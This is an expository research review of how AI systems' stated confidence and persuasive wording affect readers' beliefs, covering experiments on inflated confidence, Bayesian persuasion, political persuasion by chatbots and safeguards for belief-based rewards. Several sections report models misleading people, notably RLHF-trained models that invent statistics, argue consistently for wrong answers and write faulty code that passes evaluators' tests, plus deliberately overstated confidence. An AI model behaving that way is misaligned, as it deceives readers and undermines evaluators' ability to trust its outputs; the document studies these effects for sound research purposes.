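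## Overstated confidence that makes readers more accurate

If readers give too little weight to an AI's stated confidence, the AI can make their beliefs more accurate by claiming to be surer than it is. A false statement of confidence can therefore get a higher reader score than a true one, even though it would get a lower faithfulness score.

### Advice with inflated confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this on four tasks. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photo showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned, given a few census details. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and how sure they were on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then adjust their own.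 The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was roughly calibrated and right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task. Participants didn't find out which of their answers were right.

The researchers first used about 7,900 responses to model how people use advice. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer at all, which happened about half the time, and another predicts how far they will move. The researchers then searched for the display that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the answer the AI prefers, the display shows

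shown log-odds = α × A + β.

An honest display has α = 1 and β = 0. Changing these numbers never changes which answer the AI prefers, only how sure it looks. The best β turned out to be large, so even an answer the AI barely preferred looked fairly confident. (With α at 1, a β of 1 would turn 50% into 73%.)

The simulation predicted that final accuracy would rise by 1.9 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new American participants per task and showed each person either the honest or the inflated confidence. Inflating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

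Much of this gain probably came from people following the AI more often, since it was right on 90% of the paintings and people on their own were right on 64%. A further test, with about 25 people per group, included a display that showed the same very high confidence for every painting, so it gave no information about which answers to doubt. After adjusting for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29 points with this display, 28.5 points with the fitted one and 19 points with the honest one.

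The measures also favoured certainty. Accuracy doesn't depend on how sure people are of their final answer. The other main measure was average confidence in the right answer, with confidence in a wrong answer counted as negative. This is the linear score again, which rewards making people certain. So the experiment shows that inflated confidence can improve people's choices, but not that it makes their probabilities more accurate.

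A similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Its advice raised accuracy by 6.5 points when it was underconfident, 11.9 when it was calibrated and 7.2 when it was overconfident. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. This AI was wrong more often than the one in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, so following it more often was riskier.

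### A cautious AI that improved people's own judgments

Understated confidence can help too. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one.
2. They judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead.
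3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities understated that accuracy. One group saw the original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

| What people saw in phase 2 | Calibration term in phase 1 | Calibration term in phase 3 | Rise in accuracy |
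|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | about the same | 3.0 points |
| Category only | 0.067 | about the same | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. Participants in every group began by giving far too many probabilities near 0% and 100%. By the Brier decomposition, the group that saw the cautious display started with an average score of about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They finished at about 0.22.

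They seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells were hard to judge. Neither resolution nor accuracy clearly improved more in this group than in the others. The recalibrated AI was rightly sure of most cells, but that level of certainty was too high for novices, who were right only about 70% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that inflated confidence helped people use an AI's advice. Here, understated confidence helped people judge for themselves without the AI. A developer could not get both benefits by altering a single confidence figure, because the first requires raising it and the second requires lowering it.

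### When readers discount the AI

Overstated confidence can make people's beliefs more accurate if they discount what an AI tells them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this discounting in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, using data from an earlier experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true. The average person gave the AI's verdict 0.49 times the weight of their own first impression (margin of error 0.33 to 0.67). The AI was right 75% of the time and people's first impressions only about 51.5%, so someone who knew both rates would have given the AI about 18 times the weight of their own impression.

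Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average.

To see what inflation would do, suppose a claim has a 0.70 chance of being true. Some readers discount the AI by moving only halfway from 0.50 to the figure it states. Others take the figure literally. (The result for news stories compares the AI with people's own impressions, so it doesn't establish that anyone moves exactly halfway.)

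| Stated figure | Discounting reader believes | Added to her Brier score | Literal reader believes | Added to her Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% (inflated) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

If a share d of readers discount the stated confidence, the honest figure adds 0.01d to the average Brier score and the inflated one adds 0.04(1 − d). Inflation therefore gives the better average only if d is above 0.80. A literal reader's error with the inflated figure is twice a discounting reader's error with the honest one, and the Brier score squares errors, so the literal reader's penalty is four times as large.

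A smaller exaggeration can improve average accuracy even when fewer readers discount. If half of the readers discount, stating 74% adds 0.004 to the average error, compared with 0.005 for the honest figure. In this simple model, some exaggeration always improves the average as long as anyone discounts, though the improvement may be tiny. However, the system can't state more than 100%, and it would have to state 130% to bring a discounting reader to 0.90.

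Probably no more than 80% of readers discount this much. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that about 46% of people clearly gave the AI less weight than their own impression and about 20% gave it at least as much weight. The other 34% were hard to classify, and if they all discounted too, the total would be 80%. These shares are a rough guide, because some of the 20% may still have given the AI too little weight, considering how poor their own impressions were.

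Whether overstated confidence helps also depends on why readers discount it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. If that overconfidence is why people discount the AI, readers with no view of their own would have little reason to do so, and overstating its confidence would probably mislead the people who know least about a subject. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants didn't know the subjects, and they already trusted the models' answers too much.

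Conversation may reduce discounting further. Jones and colleagues found that chatting with an AI persuaded people substantially more than a bare hint about the answer. People in the news experiment saw only a verdict, so they may have discounted it more than they would have discounted a chatbot's explanation.

### Readers who learn, compare answers or pass them on

The example assumes that readers never learn what the AI's figures mean, but they can learn this from feedback. In the dot-guessing experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong guesses in the first ten rounds but 19% in the last ten, so the exaggeration lost most of its effect.

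As readers learn how a system performs, they can also lose trust in it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw 60 answers with confidence scores, bet up to 10 cents on whether each was right, and learned the result after every bet. For some people, the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% to 100%, while for others they were all right but had low scores.

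| Answers 11 to 15 | Average winnings per question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with calibrated confidence | 5.2 cents |
| Right, with low confidence | 4.2 cents |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 4.0 cents |

After the five confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only calibrated confidence. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%). The loss of trust lasted through many calibrated answers and spread to other subjects. Confident errors in mathematics lowered bets on trivia, and vice versa.

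If a system states 90% confidence in claims that each have a 70% chance of being true, about 30 of every 100 will be wrong, when readers expect 10. These confident errors would usually be spread out, so the damage might be smaller than after five confident errors in a row. Dhuliawala and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who didn't study how people's reactions change over time.

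Overstated confidence can also mislead readers who compare answers from different systems. Suppose a student needs one example for an essay and has two to choose from. An honest system gives the first an 80% chance of being correct, and an exaggerating system gives the second 90%, although its real chance is 70%. She will pick the second, which is less reliable. Halving each figure's distance from 50% doesn't help, because she then believes them at 65% and 70% and makes the same choice.

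Exaggeration does further harm when people pass answers on. A reader who discounts the AI's stated confidence may believe a claim at 70% but repeat the "90%" to a friend who takes it literally. Lu, Wang and colleagues describe a related problem on social media, where people see an AI's verdict on a story along with the judgments of earlier users who saw the same verdict. If five users repeat an AI verdict that has a 70% chance of being right, someone who takes them for independent judges, each right 70% of the time, will put the probability at nearly 99%.

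Inflated confidence makes this copying more likely. In the researchers' model, people ignore their own impressions once they believe the AI is at least as accurate as they are. In one simulation, the AI was right 55% of the time and each person was right 70% of the time. The group settled on the right answer about 77% of the time if people judged the AI's accuracy correctly, but only 55% of the time if they overrated it enough to copy it.

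### Optimising the pair or being honest

Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that developers should optimise the person and the AI together, because the person's final decision is what matters. They compare the inflated confidence figure to a nudge that helps people understand what a probability means. On this view, insisting on an accurate figure that people predictably misuse leads to worse decisions. But they acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

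Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, rules out such exaggeration by telling the model to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has and forbidding even white lies. One reason it gives is that the model talks to so many people that a seemingly harmless lie in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The results from the betting game support this concern.

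The document defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Inflated confidence is a borderline case for the reader who discounts it. Her belief about the claim is accurate, but she wrongly thinks the AI is 90% sure. The literal reader, who takes the AI at its word, is wrong about both.

Asking people for consent would mean telling them about the inflation, which may remove its benefit. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants when the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on each answer. Most participants now recognised the overconfidence and accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results were no better overall.

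Developers can also optimise the human-AI pair without misreporting anything. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez for people who know things the AI doesn't, in which the AI's confidence is calibrated separately for each level of the person's own confidence. For example, among cases where a doctor is 60% sure and the AI gives 80%, the AI should be right 80% of the time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfectly meeting a similar condition can help people learn more efficiently how best to use the AI. The method requires people to state their own confidence, which chatbot users rarely do.

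Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's solution is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and show people its calibrated probability for the rest. This was the most accurate of the five designs they tested, though giving people no AI help on the remaining cases worked almost as well. The design is less suited to someone reading about Scipio than to a platform that labels thousands of posts, because the reader has to form a belief herself.

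People also give the AI more weight when they see its verdict before forming their own impression. In the news experiment, one AI verdict counted for about as much as 6.1 earlier users' judgments when people saw it first, and about 3.5 when they formed their own impression first. A developer could reduce readers' discounting of the AI by showing an honest figure earlier, but this would also give the AI's mistakes more weight.

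## Informing readers and persuading them

A reader score measures whether people's beliefs became more accurate, but not why. Readers may have weighed good evidence, or they may have accepted a correct answer because it was fluent. The difference matters when the system is wrong, because fluency can also make its mistakes convincing.

### How a reward for accuracy can become a reward for influence

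Training on a reader score requires an answer key. Band and colleagues used trivia questions with known answers, but many questions people ask chatbots have none. A developer might use the best available judgment instead. If that judgment is the system's own, the reward measures how closely readers agree with the system. Suppose a claim has a 0.30 chance of being true, a reader estimates 0.40, and the system incorrectly estimates 0.90. If the answer moves the reader to 0.90, her squared error against the system's estimate falls from 0.25 to 0, but the amount her belief adds to the expected Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.36.

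An answer key doesn't fully separate informing readers from persuading them. Suppose readers initially give the system's answer a probability of 0.50. Whether or not the answer is right, a plain style raises that to 0.70, and a forceful style, with more detail and a surer tone, raises it to 0.80.

| What people read | Belief in the system's answer | Expected Brier score if the system is right 80% of the time | Expected Brier score if it is right 50% of the time |
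|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain style | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Forceful style | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

If the system is right on 80% of the training questions, the forceful style scores better, so training will favour it. Because the score is proper, pushing readers' belief past 0.80 would make the average score worse. But the forceful style also raises belief in the 20% of answers that are wrong. If the system keeps this style for harder subjects, where it is right only half the time, its readers will be worse off than people who read nothing. The log-score reward encourages a system to sound less sure of answers that are less likely to be right, but the system can do this only if it can at least partly distinguish those answers from the others.

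A system can also choose which beliefs to correct. For example, a patient might believe a drug has an 80% chance of helping her and a 50% chance of making her sick, when the real chances are 50% and 20%. Correcting either belief improves her expected Brier score by 0.09, but correcting the first makes her less likely to take the drug, and correcting the second makes her more likely to. If the answer has room for only one correction, a system with a slight incentive to promote the drug can always choose the second without lowering its reader score.

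### Steering a rational reader without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far someone can steer a perfectly rational listener without lying. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the full result.

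Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she believes each incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts | Average Brier score of the judge's beliefs |
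|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0.21 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 | 0.15 |
| One that settles every case | 30 | 100 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from Kamenica and Gentzkow's numbers. The prosecutor's investigation doesn't improve the judge's verdicts, but it does make her beliefs more accurate, because she is now certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent. A reader score based on beliefs would therefore rate the prosecutor's reports as an improvement, even though he designed them to get convictions. The evaluator would notice the missing information only by comparing the judge with someone who had seen the results of a complete investigation.

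A sender who earns more when the judge's beliefs are accurate would instead reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the best policy whenever the sender's payoff is convex in the listener's belief, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Rewarding the sender for a low Brier score creates such a payoff. If a rational judge gives guilt a probability μ, her expected Brier score is μ(1 − μ), which is worst at 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end, so the sender does best by moving her to certainty with real information. A proper score therefore removes the incentive to steer readers, provided they are rational and the answer key is correct.

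The theory also implies that a sender can't change a rational reader's average belief. However the prosecutor investigates, the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 0.30 (in his best case, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0), though he can still change how often she convicts.

The judge has an advantage over most chatbot users, who don't know what the system looked up or left out. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a sender who can repeat an experiment, disclose only the most favourable result, and say nothing if no result is favourable. Under some conditions, she can steer a rational receiver as effectively as a sender who must report everything can. Real readers would probably be easier to steer, since people in disclosure games infer too little from silence.

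Language models can learn this kind of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took claims from online debates and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for assigned positions. The reward depended on how far a simulated receiver moved towards the assigned position, not on truth. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, including with receiver models not used in training. People who reviewed a sample of exchanges mostly found the receiver's changes of opinion reasonable, but Cheng and You did not test whether the trained model could persuade people.

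### Experiments that rewarded persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, tens of thousands of British adults discussed political issues with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

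GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points and one version of GPT-4o by 11.8. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge corrects for how the sender selected the evidence, so researchers could not shift her beliefs this far on average in whichever direction they chose.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Instructions and training had larger effects. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as they could.

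One of the training methods closely resembles a simulated reader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion furthest in a chosen direction, regardless of its accuracy.

The researchers then used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose.

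| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The persuasion effects in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

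The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. The number of checkable claims strongly predicted how persuasive a model was, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false ones persuaded people more. The Llama model instructed to make things up wasn't more persuasive either. Models probably persuaded people by making many claims, and made more mistakes as they did so. If that is right, training models to persuade can make them less accurate even when falsehoods aren't rewarded. A fact-checker could remove the false claims but would still let through a long list of true claims on one side of an argument.

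### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers can also unintentionally train a model to persuade. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, rewards answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after training.

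In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
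|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

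In the reading task, the original model often contradicted itself, defending one answer and then ending up with the other. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers, invented more convincing statistics, and picked out fragments of the passage that supported its case. In the programming task, its faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators made at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

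Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence for rewarding truth over approval, though the researchers did not reward accurate beliefs in readers. The models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

RLHF can make a model more misleading on one task and less misleading on another. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models play a house seller, instruction tuning raised a large Llama model's belief misalignment score from 0.20 to 0.67. When the same model gave nutrition advice, tuning lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.33. Both tasks used simulated listeners.

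### Whether readers learn which assistants to trust

Persuasive mistakes would do less harm if people soon stopped trusting systems that made them. Jones and colleagues tested whether people do this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

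The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Told the correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: one they were confidently right about | No | 38% | | 48% |
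| 4: one they were confident about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

With feedback after each conversation, people relied on helpful advisers much more than on unhelpful ones. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In the third experiment, the unhelpful adviser seemed more persuasive without feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of people with an unhelpful adviser in the first experiment followed it on the final question. People trusted advisers highly at the start and trusted them less after learning about their errors.

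The fourth experiment also used other participants as advisers, and a good record helped these advisers much less. Participants followed 51% of helpful human advisers and 45% of mixed ones. The human advisers often didn't know why their assigned answer was right, and some defended true answers with invented facts.

The first experiment also shows how persuasion can worsen a reader score. On the final question, participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76% during the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. If zero confidence means a belief of 0.50, and everyone had the average confidence, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.26 to 0.42. With zero confidence, they would have scored 0.25.

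The AI advisers succeeded only slightly more often when arguing for the correct answer (81%) than for the wrong one (71%), based on first and final questions, where an adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. The gap was about one percentage point for people with 50% confidence in their answer and about 17 points for those with 90%. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which is where arguing for the correct answer helped least. High confidence wasn't a reliable defence either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

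People sometimes noticed an adviser's errors without trusting it less. In the experiments without feedback, they resisted false claims more than true ones in the early conversations, but on the last question they followed the unhelpful adviser as readily as the helpful one. Even people who knew their adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

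These advisers had instructions to persuade, and participants earned nothing extra for being right, so people probably follow an ordinary chatbot less readily than these figures suggest. Most of the evidence also comes from American students answering reasoning puzzles. Still, the results suggest that developers can't count on readers to correct for a persuasive system's errors.

### Safeguards for belief-based rewards

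As a safeguard, a developer could first fix the claims an answer will make, then let the reward affect only their wording, order and expressions of uncertainty. A separate checker would reject any version that added, dropped or changed a claim, so the system could not increase its reward by inventing evidence or adding claims.

In the closest test with people, Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, instructing the AI to be accurate reduced the rise in belief but didn't stop it, because the AI could still choose its facts selectively. Holding the content fixed during training limits such selection, but only if the original set of claims was balanced. In the same experiment, later corrections reversed the effect on belief.

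The same experiments give a reason not to use readers' own ratings as the safeguard. People whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory found the AI more informative than people whose AI argued against one did, and they came away trusting AI more.

Another safeguard is to test readers on questions that the system couldn't see while writing. Otherwise, it can focus on the beliefs that are scored and neglect or distort the rest. Band and colleagues' training lacked this safeguard, because each request nearly revealed the question. Hidden questions also need to be hard to predict. Wen and colleagues' model wrote faulty programs that could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though it had never seen them. Hidden questions about a medical answer should therefore cover harms as well as benefits, and conclusions that a reader might draw as well as facts in the text. No experiment here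 has tested whether such questions prevent a belief-based reward from teaching persuasion.

Researchers can also have the system argue for false claims and measure

truth advantage = movement towards true claims − movement towards false claims.

Suppose that before training, a system moves readers 10 points towards true claims and 6 points towards false ones when told to argue for them. If those figures rise to 16 and 12 after training, the system has become more persuasive in general, and its truth advantage is still 4 points. If they are 16 and 6, it has become more persuasive only when arguing for true claims, and its truth advantage has grown to 10 points. A test using only true claims would show the same 6-point improvement in both cases.

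Studies by Costello and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues have compared how well models persuade real people of true and false claims, but neither made the comparison before and after training a model on a reader score. The test is also limited because some models won't argue for falsehoods. GPT-5.2, for example, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Jones and colleagues also point out that a true claim is usually the answer the model would have given by itself. An apparent truth advantage may just mean that models argue better for answers they already favour, in which case it would disappear on the questions they get wrong.

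Testing answers on readers with different priors would expose those that push everyone the same way. Suppose a claim has a 0.60 chance of being true, and one reader starts at 0.30 and another at 0.90. An informative answer brings both to 0.60. A one-sided answer might bring the first to 0.60 and the second to 0.95. If the evaluator tests only the first reader, the two answers look equally good. If the evaluator tests both, the one-sided answer adds an average of 0.061 to the Brier score. This safeguard also needs testing with people. It works only if the reward is for accuracy, because practice on varied courts usually made Cheng, Shen and colleagues' simulated prosecutors more persuasive.

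Finally, developers can restrict the methods a system uses to influence readers, whatever effect those methods have on readers' beliefs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude does this with its rule against overstated confidence. But the constitution describes what the company wants, and isn't evidence of how the model behaves after training on a reader score.

A simpler rule, such as "inform, not persuade", would need a careful definition. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, so a system could follow a loose version of the rule and still be highly persuasive. The rule would have to cover what an answer leaves out, such as the best evidence on the other side. A developer could test the rule by giving it to half of the models in a training experiment and comparing the two halves' truth advantage afterwards.

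### Why unmeasured wording is not neutral

Every way of writing an answer affects what readers believe, so developers can't stay neutral by having systems state the facts and leave the rest to the reader, as some people may feel they should. In the ten-claim example, the four ways of presenting a doubtful claim left readers with four different beliefs. Even leaving the claim out had an effect, because it kept from readers information that would have doubled their belief.

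Training methods that ignore readers' beliefs still influence how a model handles an uncertain claim. A reward for factual precision favours deleting the claim. A reward for approval can favour making it sound convincing, as Wen and colleagues found even though nobody had asked their models to persuade. Developers looking only at approval would have concluded that the models had improved, but measuring what people believed about the wrong answers revealed the harm.

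This is a good argument for measuring beliefs but a weaker one for using them as a reward. A developer can train a system in some other way and use a reader score only to check the result, which gives the system much less opportunity to learn to exploit its readers. The check has to be occasional, because picking the best of many versions by their scores is also a form of optimisation. Hackenburg and colleagues made open models 2.3 points more persuasive just by choosing among a dozen replies at each turn.
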